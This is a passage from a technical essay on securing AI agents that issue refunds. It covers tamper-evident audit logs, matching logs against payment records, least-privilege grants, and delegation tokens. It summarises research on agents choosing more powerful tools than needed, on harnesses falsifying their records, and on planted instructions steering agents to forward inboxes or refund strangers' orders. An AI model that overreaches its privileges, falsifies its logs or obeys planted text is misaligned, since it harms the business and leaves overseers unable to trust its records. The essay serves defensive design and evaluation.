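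This check misses two kinds of tampering. Somebody who controls the log and the signing key can change record 51 and recalculate everything after it. Deleting the last ten records leaves a shorter chain with no break in it. To detect either, another party must hold a hash from the original chain that is recent enough to cover the affected records.

Commey's broker sends the agent a receipt with each record's hash and signature. If someone cuts records from the end of the log, the receipts for those records can reveal it. But a manipulated agent can't be relied on to produce its receipts, so the shop could instead send the latest hash every few minutes to its accountant or a public time-stamping service.

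Hartman would also keep the log under separate control. Both parts of the broker can add entries to its write-once storage, but neither can alter or delete them. An intruder who takes over the broker can still write false entries or omit true ones from then on, but must also break into the log to erase evidence of the break-in. The draft relies on hash chaining to verify the log, but its feature lists include that check only at the most advanced of three levels, so a company with the basic version would have to trust its storage.

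Neither chaining nor custody prevents a bad refund. They make it harder to hide one afterwards, and only if somebody verifies the chain.

### Matching changes to records in both directions

A log can be intact and still be wrong, so the shop also needs to compare it with what happened. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) gives a test that uses two lists. The first contains the changes observable by comparing the system before and after a run. The second contains the actions that the log records as approved and successfully carried out. The test reduces each entry to its operation and target, such as "refund, order 4417". The log passes if the two lists then match exactly, including the number of times each entry appears.

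For the shop, D is the payment service's list of refunds. A refund that is in D but not in S either bypassed the broker or wasn't recorded by it. An entry that is in S but not in D is either false or describes a call that failed unnoticed. If both kinds of mismatch appear together, the broker may have approved a refund on one order and paid it on another. Refunds in progress need a few minutes before they count as mismatches.

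Metere ran 27,000 simulations, some clean and some with a planted fault. The test caught every fault and raised no false alarms. The planted faults were the four kinds that the definition rules out, so the result mainly confirms that the software applies the definition correctly. The test comes from software called Enclawed, which is also the name of Metere's company.

The test misses changes that have the right target but the wrong content. If the log shows a $40 refund on order 4417 and the service paid $400, the operation and the target still match, so the shop should compare amounts as well. Reading a customer's address changes nothing, so it never appears in D. To find unrecorded reads, the shop needs an access log from the service that holds the addresses. The test also can't distinguish the agent's change from one that somebody else made to the same order at the same time.

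#### Why an agent's own log can't prove completeness

D must come from a source other than the log under test. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, shows why with the example of a firm whose agent sends emails. The same argument applies to refunds.

Suppose the agent keeps its own log, which shows two refunds, both approved. The agent may have made only those two, or it may have made a third without approval and left it out. The log is the same in either case, so no method that reads only the log can establish that every refund had approval. Signatures and hash chains don't change this, because they verify in both cases.

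A claim that every refund was approved is much easier to disprove than to prove. One refund in the payment service's records with no matching entry in a complete list of approvals disproves it. Proving it requires records that would have shown any unapproved refund.

In one of Zhao's constructed examples, the agent's signed log contains three emails, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth, but an employee could also have used the account, so the auditor can't reach a verdict. The shop can avoid this problem by giving its agent an account with the payment service that nobody else uses.

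*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same point with real agent software. An agent's harness is the program that runs the model, calls its tools and records what happened. The researchers made one harness falsify its record in 28 runs, leaving out a reply from the model in 14 and inventing a sentence in the other 14. The harness's own hash chain verified all 28 records. Comparing them with a second log, kept outside the harness, exposed every falsehood.

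Harnesses also lose information without anyone tampering with them. In 19 of 28 ordinary runs, SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, rejected tool calls that the model had sent and recorded neither the calls nor the rejections. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

Mechanically comparing two logs detected altered records far more reliably than carefully reading one. One of the better model reviewers, reading a single log, flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of clean ones. Human reviewers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%. Using rules fixed before the runs, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and its search for invented or changed entries flagged none of the 84 clean records.

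An earlier test detected 109 of 115 alterations. With only the exceptions named in advance, it also flagged 37 of the 115 clean records. The researchers then added exceptions that reduced these false alarms to one, but they wrote some of them after reading the records, so the false alarm rate is harder to judge than the detection rate.

The second log has gaps of its own. It records the traffic between the harness and the model, and a tool's last output in a run never goes back to the model. For that output, the log contains only a code that shows whether the program succeeded.

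The broker's log is better evidence than the agent's, because a properly confined agent can't write to the broker's log. But the shop runs the broker and could alter the log, so an outside auditor has reason to doubt it and should compare it with the payment service's own records.

### Outages, cost and privacy

If every action requires an audit record first, a log outage stops the refunds. Hartman accepts this and has the broker issue nothing while the log is down. Low-risk requests can still continue when only the approval service is down.

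An attacker who fills the log's disk can therefore stop the shop's refunds. This is less harmful than letting the broker continue without a log, because an attacker could then fill the disk and take money without leaving a record.

Hartman also warns that staff under pressure will build undocumented workarounds if a broker refuses too many requests. The draft provides an official emergency bypass. Two people must authorise it, it lasts 30 minutes by default, and a review must follow. The bypass skips the policy check but still writes to the log, so it does not help when the log has failed. Metere goes further and rules out any switch that turns off the log or the approval step.

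The shop has better options than an emergency switch. It can keep a second log in separate custody and continue if either log confirms the record. Storing records on the broker's own disk until the log is working again is weaker, because an intruder in the broker could change them before they reach the log. Staff can also make urgent refunds by hand on the payment service's website, which keeps its own record.

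A customer waiting for a refund won't notice even ten milliseconds of logging delay. On one developer's computer, Faramesh took a median of 0.71 milliseconds to record a decision, and 95% of records took no more than 3.18 milliseconds. The delay could matter more for a coding agent that reads thousands of small files. Commey's broker managed about 200 small file reads a second for one client and about 300 for several, because it handles one request at a time and syncs the replay log for each. Using one sync for several waiting requests could raise that limit without weakening the rule.

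The space a second log needs depends on how much it copies. Dai and colleagues' log needed 1.08 times the space of the records it checked. In practice it took 2.78 times, because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each version.

Privacy is the hardest objection to answer. A complete log of the support agent's work would contain names, addresses and complaints, in storage designed so that nobody can delete anything, and it would be worth stealing. Zhao recommends that the second log keep only the fields needed to settle the claim in question, with limits on who can read them and for how long. To check refunds, the shop needs the order number, the amount, the time, the agent, the approval and the payment service's reference, but not the customer's address or his account of the lamp. The agent's written justification needs particular care because the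 model may copy personal details into it.

If some text is still worth keeping for investigations, the shop can store it in an ordinary database and put only its hash in the chain. If the customer later asks for deletion, the shop can delete the text and the chain will still verify. A plain hash of something guessable, such as a phone number, gives little protection, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match. Adding a long random value before hashing prevents this, provided the shop stores that value with the text and deletes both together.

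A log can also leave out too much. If the shop drops the amounts to keep its log small, it can no longer distinguish a $40 refund from a $400 one when it compares the log with the payment service's records.

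## How large a grant should be

A broker can check and log every request correctly and still let an agent do too much, because it checks requests against a grant that somebody may have drawn too wide. To compare sizes, treat a grant as a set G of pairs, each made up of an action and the resource it acts on, such as "refund up to $40" and "order 4417". Let N be the set of pairs that the task needs. The excess is whatever lies in G but not in N, and the shortfall is whatever lies in N but not in G:

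excess = G \ N

shortfall = N \ G

For the cracked lamp, N has two pairs: read order 4417, and refund $40 on it. The shop's old payment key had a large excess because it allowed any refund on any order, and a shortfall because it couldn't look up an order. A perfect grant would equal N, but the shop seldom knows N beforehand. It has to risk either an excess, which an attacker can use, or a shortfall, which stops honest work or sends another request to the support manager's phone.

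As with the counts of unused permissions, the number of excess pairs is a poor measure of danger.

### Where the refund grant can be cut

The shop can narrow the refund grant in six ways, and each cut can go too far.

| Dimension | Loose | Cut to fit this refund | What fails if the cut is too tight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Orders, payments and email | Orders and payments | The agent can't send the customer a confirmation |
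| Operation | Anything the payment service offers | Refunds | The agent can't cancel a duplicate charge |
| Record | Every order | Order 4417 | The customer mistyped the number and meant 4471 |
| Amount | Up to $100 | $40 | The shop also owes $6 for postage |
| Duration | Until somebody cancels it | 60 seconds | The payment service is slow and the token expires |
| Number of uses | Unlimited | One | The reply gets lost and the agent can't retry |

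The pairs in G cover the tool, the operation, the record and the amount. Duration and number of uses determine how long each pair stays in G.

A tight limit on one part of a grant can partly make up for a limit that the service doesn't support. If the payment service can't tie a token to one order, a single-use token capped at $40 still keeps the loss to $40 at most, although the money may go to the wrong customer.

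### Why there may be no smallest grant

Least privilege seems to require the smallest grant that covers the task, but more than one grant may qualify as the smallest. Suppose the order lookup accepts scope *a* or *b*, and the refund accepts *b* or *c*. The agent can do both with {*b*} or with {*a*, *c*}. Removing any scope from either set breaks the task, and neither set contains the other.

The shop can't tell which set is safer from the names of the scopes, because each scope may permit other things too. For example, *b* might also let the agent reopen old complaints, while *c* might also cover refunds to wholesale customers. The shop then has to decide which of those extra permissions it would rather grant.

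Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, used the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish to measure how often a task has more than one minimal grant. Xu compares grants by the full set of operations they permit. A grant is minimal if it covers the task and no other grant that covers the task permits only some of the same operations. Of any two minimal grants for a task, each permits something the other doesn't.

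Google's tables cover 517 APIs with 23,852 methods, and 46% of the methods that require a scope accept more than one. Xu built 2,822 tasks, each consisting of all the methods for one kind of resource, and 3.2% of the tasks had no single smallest grant. For Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, the share was 29.8% to 33.3%, depending on the type of access. Xu attributes Google's lower figure to its finer scopes.

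The competing grants can differ a great deal. To read the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, an agent can use either of two minimal scopes:

| Scope | Methods permitted | Services reached | Methods that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 10 | 144 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 27 | 61 |

The `bigquery` scope reaches fewer services than the read-only scope but permits more changes. It is odd that a read-only scope permits any changes, but Xu infers them from the type of web request and the method's name, which may misclassify some reads as changes. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can send email might be safer with `bigquery`, since an attacker could make it leak whatever it can read. If the main worry is that the agent will damage something by mistake, the read-only scope is better.

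A single privilege score can hide the difference between a broad permission and a narrow one. Microsoft rates its permissions from 1 to 4. Two of them are minimal for listing and creating permission grants, and both are rated 4, but one gives access to 355 endpoints and the other to 11.

Xu's percentages describe tasks generated from the tables, so they don't predict how often a working agent will face such a choice. But they show that a program that returns a single minimal grant may be picking it from several by a rule that nobody chose. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

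### Computing scopes and hiding tools

MiniScope, a 2025 system, computes a minimal set of OAuth scopes for an agent's plan. As Xu describes it, MiniScope first works out which scopes contain which others, across ten applications. It then solves an integer program to choose a set that covers the plan, and asks the user to approve the result. An integer program here is an optimisation problem in which each scope is either included (1) or excluded (0).

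For the two calls above, such a program would look like this, where *w* is the cost assigned to each scope:

minimise w_a·x_a + w_b·x_b + w_c·x_c

subject to x_a + x_b ≥ 1 and x_b + x_c ≥ 1

The program picks {*b*} if *b* has a lower weight than *a* and *c* combined, and {*a*, *c*} if it has a higher one. The weights, which someone has to set, therefore determine which risk the shop accepts. According to Xu, MiniScope's paper doesn't discuss whether its answer is unique.

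AgenTRIM restricts which tools the agent is offered at each step. A support agent reading a complaint might have only the order lookup tool, and gain the refund tool once it has found the order. This limits unneeded access at each step, but a refund tool that accepts any order and amount still gives the agent more access than it needs to refund one lamp.

Other researchers' published accounts of MiniScope and AgenTRIM don't include how often either system refuses a call that the agent needs. MiniScope's set covers every call in the plan by construction, so it should refuse needed calls mostly when the plan changes. AgenTRIM can refuse one whenever it misjudges the next step. Among the defences that Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tested in *Progent* was a cruder filter that picks the tools once at the start and ignores their arguments. It let more attacks through than their own system, and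 agents using it completed fewer tasks, because it had to allow or block each tool as a whole.

### Progent: narrowing is automatic, widening needs approval

Progent writes rules for both tools and arguments, and revises them as the agent works. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the jobs listed in an email from Alice:

1. A language model reads the request and the list of available tools, and drafts a policy. So far, it allows only a search for Alice's email.
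2. Progent compares every tool call with the policy and refuses any call that no rule allows.
3. After each call, a model decides whether the policy may need changing. It makes this decision without seeing what the tool returned, since an attacker may have written that. If a change seems necessary, a model drafts a new policy with the result in view.
4. A solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic, checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one didn't. If it doesn't, the change takes effect automatically. If it does, somebody has to approve it.

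In her email, Alice asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted to the user's Slack account. Adding the mail reader and the Slack tool is an expansion. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, Progent can restrict messages to that name without asking anyone. If one of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, following it would require adding the email tool, which is another expansion that the approver can refuse. Replacing one permitted recipient with another is also an expansion, even though the number of permissions stays the same.

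Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures whether planted instructions can hijack agents doing banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. With Progent, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second benchmark, ASB, from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate ones.

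The researchers set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, as a worst case. The solver therefore contributed little to these results, which mainly measure how well a language model writes policies. The initial policy without updates reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so this reviewer would have had far fewer decisions to make than one who approved every call.

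*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may lead Progent to loosen its own rules. The solver makes such a change visible, but it can't distinguish an attacker's expansion from one the task requires. The approver has to make that distinction, and approvers often approve what they are asked to.

The evaluation of Progent measures shortfall only indirectly, through task completion. Agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it, but Shi and colleagues don't count wrongly refused calls. The completion rate may miss some of these calls, because an agent can try another tool after a refusal and still finish. On AgentDojo, the researchers also allowed harmless read-only tools in every task, accepting some excess access to avoid a shortfall.

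### PAuth: each service works out what to expect

Progent checks calls between the agent and its tools, while PAuth checks them at the service that receives them. PAuth also handles amounts that aren't known when the task begins, which an ordinary OAuth scope can't express. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi card balance from their Chase account if that card balance is over $1,000.

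1. The user signs the text of the task, and both banks receive it.
2. Each bank's own language model translates the text into a short program. The model has no access to websites or emails, so an attacker can't plant instructions there for it to read.
3. Ordinary code extracts the part of the program that concerns the bank's own call. Chase will expect a payment to Citi of a quarter of the balance, and only if the balance exceeds $1,000.
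4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope", which records both the number and where it came from.
5. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, repeats the calculation and accepts the payment.

If the agent requests $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user. G therefore contains a single payment, and a formula determines its amount.

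The researchers ran 100 legitimate tasks and 634 calls that deviated from them, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a condition. PAuth blocked all 634. It authorised 71 of the 100 tasks as originally worded and asked the user about the other 29 because their wording left details unspecified. One task was to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels" on Slack. After the researchers rewrote the tasks to name every channel, amount and time, PAuth authorised all 100.

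PAuth blocked the 634 calls by asking the user for permission, so a careless user could still have approved any of them. Vague instructions caused the 29 extra questions. Sharma and colleagues don't class these as errors, since the services could not determine what the user meant, but the user would still have to answer them.

Even clear instructions can be interpreted in unintended ways. In one task, the user asks the agent to refund "that 10.00 I just got from my friend", and PAuth's rule selects the first recent incoming payment of exactly that amount. If two people had each sent $10, the agent might refund the wrong person.

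The translation costs between $0.002 and $0.038 a task, depending on the model, and each service has to do its own translation. Each service also sees the text of the task, so a payment company would see a customer's complaint about a lamp. Few services are ready to do this work. The researchers suggest instead using a trusted proxy that holds the OAuth tokens and runs the checks on a service's behalf. This proxy would be a credential broker that makes the calls itself.

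### Whether agents choose the less powerful tool

A grant sometimes has to include both an ordinary tool and a powerful one, so the agent decides how much of its authority to use. ToolPrivBench, the benchmark from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), measures that decision. The earlier finding that six of 11 agents often picked a more powerful tool than they needed comes from the same paper.

Each of the benchmark's 544 scenarios offers three ordinary tools and three powerful ones, and any of the six can finish the job. To change an employee's manager, for instance, the agent can use the normal personnel system or bypass that system's safeguards by writing directly to the database. The benchmark's builders checked that the ordinary tools were sufficient, since an agent that needs the powerful tool isn't overreaching. They also discarded cases where it was unclear which tool had more privilege,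 which avoids the kind of ambiguity Xu found.

In the main test, the first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, and the second works. The powerful tools work on the first call. Under the benchmark's main measure, an agent overreaches if it uses a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested whether labels would help (*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*). They ran the scenarios on eight models under five conditions. One condition added nothing, and another added irrelevant labels giving typical response times. In a third, each tool's description ended with its privilege class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. In a fourth, the model was told to prefer the least privilege and to retry at the same level after an error. The fifth combined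 the privilege labels with this instruction.

The combination helped Qwen3.5-397B, one of the larger models, most:

| What the model received | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |
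| Response-time labels | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |

Privilege labels alone halved early overreach, mostly by delaying it. The model tried each ordinary tool once, received three errors and then used a powerful tool. On DeepSeek-v3.2, labels reduced early overreach from 18.6% to 5.7% but raised the use of powerful tools at any point from 62.9% to 71.3%. The instruction probably worked better on Qwen because it told the model to retry. Response-time labels didn't reduce overreach on any model, so the effect depends on the labels' content.

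Some models overreached less but also completed less of the work. With privilege labels, Llama-3.1-8B completed 45.2% of scenarios, down from 82.0%, and often called tools that didn't exist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool under any condition, but with nothing added it completed only 19.9% of scenarios, because it usually stopped after three errors and reported the problem.

These rates shouldn't be used to predict everyday behaviour, since few real services fail on the first call to every ordinary tool. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios without the errors and overreached early in 56.6% with them. Results can also vary between set-ups. The original paper reported 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, but Parkinson and colleagues measured 12.9%.

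A simple improvement could be for brokers to include an instruction to retry the same call in their reply when a service is briefly unavailable. An error message without that instruction may lead the agent to try a more powerful tool.

In a related test, Xu asked six models to pick the grant with the least extra authority from a list of sufficient grants. They picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. In 22.1%, however, another grant on the list was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures and better on at least one. A model can therefore pick a minimal grant almost every time and still be a poor judge of which grant to hold. It is safer to leave the powerful tool out of the grant when the task allows, and to use labels and instructions when both tools have to stay.

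### When the agent learns what it needs along the way

Unlike the refund agent, a coding agent asked to repair a failing build may not know which repository contains the fault until it reads the error log. Designers can give it a broad grant in advance, let it request more access as it works, or derive a grant from the task.

| | Broad grant fixed in advance | Requests as the work proceeds | Grant derived from the task |
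|---|---|---|---|
| Excess | Everything that other tasks might need | Small at first, but grows if old permissions don't expire | Small if the derivation is right |
| Shortfall | Rare | Frequent, and each one costs a request | Likely when the description omits something |
| Main influence on its size | The owner's guess about future tasks | Whoever approves the requests | Whoever wrote the task |

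An agent that requests access one step at a time can end up with no more authority than one that plans ahead. Xu simulated 23,448 workflows on Google's APIs in which a program took the narrowest scope available at each step. In at least 98.8% of them, the program ended with the same authority as if it had chosen scopes for the whole workflow at once. The simulation doesn't cover excess authority that remains after a step is over, which expiry has to remove.

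Deriving a grant from the task involves a trade-off in timing. CapScope, the system in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), predicts an upper limit on access for a coding task before the agent sees any repository text or tool output, so instructions planted in the code can't influence the limit. But the prediction also can't take account of the error log, so the limit may exclude a repository that the agent turns out to need. A system that waits for the log can better estimate what access the agent needs, but an attacker may have had a chance to write some of what the system reads.

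*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* tries to avoid this problem by combining fixed limits with temporary extensions. The agent always holds a small set of baseline permissions and can temporarily gain more within limits set by its owner. Each extension expires, after at most an hour for read access and 20 minutes for write access in the paper's example. No session may ever hold certain combinations of permissions, such as access to untrusted text and sensitive data together with a way to send information out.

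Borrowed permissions use up the budget mentioned earlier at this rate:

cost per minute = s × Σ(h × w)

Here *w* is the power of each borrowed permission: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *h* rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier *s* equals 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination of properties that the session already has. If the session has one of the three properties in a forbidden combination, *s* is 1.5. If it has two, *s* is 3, and the broker refuses the third.

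In a simulated build repair, the agent first borrows read access and adds write access only after it finds the fault. It returns both when it finishes, having used 93 units. Borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240. In a second simulation, an attacker steers the agent into trying to read and publish private repositories. The agent gets read access to eight of the 48 repositories before the budget runs out, and the ceiling stops it from publishing any of them. The ceiling would still apply after the read access expired, because the session records what kinds of data the agent could have seen.

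The same rule also hinders legitimate work. A developer who wants to move private code into a public repository would need an exception from the owner, and an attacker could deliberately use up the budget to delay legitimate tasks. The weights are illustrative, so the simulations aren't evidence of how the rule would perform. Parkinson and colleagues' experiment tested only whether agents respond to visible costs, without enforcing a budget, and its results suggest that limiting agents would depend largely on enforcement.

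### When the task description is the attack

Progent assumes that the user's request is honest, and PAuth assumes that the user reads every task carefully before signing it. Both assumptions are reasonable when the user owns the account. They may not hold when a shop's customer messages its agent, because the customer's message is the task but the payment account belongs to the shop.

Suppose the customer with the cracked lamp writes, "Please refund $100 each on orders 4417 and 5120." Order 5120 belongs to a stranger. If the shop uses a fixed grant for any order up to $100, the message doesn't change the grant, but the agent can already pay both refunds. If the agent starts with access to order 4417 alone and has to ask for more, a rule or a person can refuse its request for order 5120. If the shop derives the grant from the message, the grant includes both orders, and every later check will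 pass because the refund on the stranger's order matches the task exactly.

A grant derived from text is therefore only as trustworthy as that text. As with tokens for single orders, the list of orders should come from the customer's login, and his message should only narrow it. The customer could still ask for too much on his own order.

An outer limit contains the mistakes that remain. Let G_owner be the most that the shop would ever allow the agent, and G_task the grant derived for this conversation. The broker should permit only what lies in both:

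G = G_owner ∩ G_task

The customer's message, however persuasive, can then change G only within the owner's limit. Progent supports something similar through fixed rules that apply to every task, but the shop would have to write them as prohibitions, because a fixed rule overrides the task's policy whether it forbids a call or permits it. If the shop wrote "allow refunds up to $100" as a fixed rule, Progent would allow a $100 refund on order 5120 without checking the narrower policy for the lamp.

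The agent can also corrupt an honest task description. In PAuth, a user may ask for a report to go to the third address in a contacts file. The services can't check that address, so the agent may look it up, write it into the task and highlight it for the user to confirm. An agent under an attacker's control could write in the attacker's address instead. PAuth relies on the user to notice this before signing, because the email service will then accept the message as part of the task. A broker could improve on this by fetching the contacts file itself and checking the address against it.

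## Passing part of a grant to another agent

So far the support agent has issued refunds itself. Suppose the shop adds a payments agent that only issues refunds, so that the agent reading customers' messages no longer calls the payment service. The support agent reads the complaint about the lamp, decides on a $40 refund and asks the payments agent to issue it. The payments agent now needs authority too, and the shop has to decide how much.

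Say the support agent holds a token that, for ten minutes, lets it read orders and refund up to $100 on any of them. It can forward that token to another agent, or first exchange it for one made for this job.

| | Forwarded token | Exchanged token |
|---|---|---|
| Orders covered | Any | 4417 |
| Largest refund | $100 | $40 |
| Can read orders | Yes | No |
| Lifetime | Whatever is left of ten minutes | 60 seconds |
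| Agent named in the payment service's log | Support agent | Payments agent, acting for the support agent |

If the token is sender-constrained, forwarding it won't work unless the support agent also shares its private key, which would defeat the key's purpose.

### Authority may only narrow

The rule for every handover is attenuation, which means that the recipient never gets more than the giver had. If G₀ is the support agent's grant, G₁ the payments agent's, and so on down the chain, then:

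G₀ ⊇ G₁ ⊇ … ⊇ Gₙ

A broker can enforce this by comparing each request R with the giver's grant and issuing only what lies in both:

Gᵢ₊₁ = Gᵢ ∩ Rᵢ₊₁

It isn't always obvious whether one limit is narrower than another. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026), a proposal from Accenture Labs, describes a user who gives a coordinating agent $5,000 to plan a trip to Paris. The coordinator gives a flight agent $1,500 and permission to hold seats, but not yet to pay for them. The airline's booking service checks that each step in the chain narrowed the one before, though according to a footnote this check depends on the domain. For example, whether a €90 limit is narrower than a $100 limit depends on the day's exchange rate.

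Limiting total spending is harder, because the rule compares each recipient only with its giver. If the coordinator gives the flight agent $1,500 and a hotel agent $4,000, each amount is below the coordinator's $5,000 budget, but together the agents can spend $5,500. To prevent this, the broker has to deduct each allowance from the coordinator's budget when it issues the token.

A chain can also grow too long for anyone to follow. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Ziling Zhou, 2026) puts a counter in each agent's certificate, and the counter must decrease at every handover. The payments agent can't pass the refund on to another agent if its counter is at zero.

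### OAuth token exchange

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define the standard way to trade one OAuth token for another. The support agent sends the authorization server, which here is the broker, its own token and a second token that identifies the payments agent. It also names the service and the scope it wants. If the broker agrees, the new token might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://broker.shop.example",
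  "aud": "https://payments.shop.example",
  "exp": 1794492247,
  "sub": "support-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "payments-agent" },
  "scope": "refunds:create",
  "order": "4417",
  "max_amount_usd": 40
}
```

The `act` field names the acting agent, and `sub` names the one it acts for. If the support agent leaves out the second token, the result is impersonation, meaning the new token names only the support agent, so the payment service can't tell the two agents apart. The support agent's token can also carry a `may_act` field naming the payments agent, so the broker can refuse an exchange on behalf of any other program.

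The shop added the `order` and `max_amount_usd` fields itself, and they have no effect unless the payment service checks them. The standard suggests using scope to prevent abuse but leaves it to the server's policy whether the new token must be narrower, so the shop has to write that rule into its broker.

If an agent names two scopes and two services in one request, it is asking for both scopes at both services, which can accidentally widen its access. An agent that needs to read from the order system and issue refunds through the payment service should therefore make two exchanges, one for each service.

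If the payments agent passes the job to a third agent, the earlier agents appear in nested `act` fields. Under the standard, these fields are only informational, and the payment service must base its decision on the current agent. It can't, for example, refuse a refund because a suspended agent appears earlier in the chain, so the broker has to check for suspended agents during the exchange.

Two individual drafts submitted to the IETF try to fill gaps in the standard. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six profiles for recording a chain, because the standard has no common rules for validating a chain across several exchanges. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that different kinds of OAuth token have no consistent way to represent the acting agent.

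### Macaroons and Biscuit

Token exchange requires a call to the broker at every handover. With a macaroon, a token format from researchers at Google and two universities, the holder can narrow its own token without contacting anyone. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, build it from HMAC, a keyed hash that nobody can compute without the key. The payment service keeps a secret root key K, and the calculation runs like this:

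s₀ = HMAC(K, token identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "order = 4417")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "amount ≤ 40")

The support agent holds the identifier and s₀. It adds the two restrictions, called caveats, and gives the payments agent the identifier, the caveats and s₂. The payments agent can't remove a caveat, because it would need s₁ or s₀ and can't compute either from s₂. It can add "amount ≤ 4000", but that gives it no extra authority, because every caveat has to hold. The payment service repeats the calculation from K and compares the result with s₂.

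A caveat can also require proof from a third party. The shop could require a fresh statement from its approval system that the support manager has agreed to the refund, and the payment service would reject the macaroon without that statement.

But only a service that has K can check a macaroon. Biscuit, which Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) introduced, removes this limit by replacing the shared secret with public-key signatures. According to the Biscuit library's documentation, any service can verify a token with public information alone. Macaroon caveats are also bare strings of bytes, so each service has to invent its own way of writing and testing them. Biscuit has a logic language for this, in which the refund limit would look roughly like this:

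```text
check if operation("refund"), order("4417"), amount($a), $a <= 40
```

Biscuit is now an open-source project at the Eclipse Foundation, with versions for Rust, Java, Python and other languages.

Both formats prevent anyone from widening a token, but they don't require an agent to narrow it before passing it on. A manipulated support agent can forward its macaroon without adding caveats, and the payment service will accept it. I'd therefore have the broker add the caveats before any agent receives the token, even though this gives up some of the convenience of working offline. South prefers token exchange where one organisation manages all the agents, because it keeps policy in one place and simplifies revocation. For looser networks of agents, South considers the offline formats better suited.

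### Delegation Without Trust

In *Delegation Without Trust*, dated 31 August 2026, Dantuluri and Sundi checked four tools for building multi-agent systems to see how much of this they provide, then built a broker to supply what was missing. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a related product called LLM Shield. Their paper makes the same worst-case assumption as Hartman's draft and examines whether an agent under an attacker's control can still exceed the authority it received.

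It considers four threats:

- A manipulated agent uses its real authority for an attacker (the confused deputy).
- An attacker steals a token and replays it from elsewhere.
- Planted text leads an agent to acquire or use permissions that its task doesn't need.
- A compromised sub-agent has more authority than its task requires.

Dantuluri and Sundi derive eight requirements from these. The last column below shows how they rate what the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules provide by default.

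| Requirement | For the payments agent | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable chain | Its token leads back to a person's grant | Partial |
| Narrowing at each handover | It gets $40 on order 4417 and no more | No |
| Sender-constrained tokens | A copied token is useless elsewhere | Partial |
| Short lifetimes | The token lasts a minute | Yes |
| Key rotation | Its keys change automatically | Partial |
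| Revocation that spreads | Cancelling the support agent's authority reaches it promptly | Partial |
| Tamper-evident audit | The log ties the refund to the chain | No |
| Decisions outside the model | The broker decides, whatever the model says | Partial |

LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three popular frameworks for building agents, provide none of the eight by default, and their defaults prevent none of the four threats. MCP's rules partly prevent token replay, because a token for one server doesn't work at another, but they don't prevent the other three threats.

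The evidence is uneven because Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent but only inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and only read the MCP specification. A separate audit by Mellafe Zuvic reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph. The MCP ratings are less certain, since MCP gets no credit for key rotation or revocation and partial credit for audit in another table in the same paper. None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system, so the finding is a warning to developers who rely on the defaults and does not cover agents that already sit behind a broker.

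#### What the broker's results mean

The broker, about 160 lines of Python, narrows the token at every handover, ties it to the receiving agent's workload identity, and checks every tool call. It blocked all four threats, while a comparison system blocked none. That system was almost certain to fail, because Dantuluri and Sundi built it with a single broad token for every agent and left all decisions to the model.

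The broker also resisted 11 attacks on its own design, such as removing caveats, delegating a token that the agent didn't hold, and using a token whose parent had been revoked. In a further test, as the designers expected, an attacker who could present the victim's workload identity was able to use the victim's stolen token. The protection is therefore only as good as the checks that SPIRE, or a similar system, makes on the running program.

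The broker accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. With a sound keyed hash, the chance of guessing a valid signature is negligible, so this mainly tests for programming mistakes.

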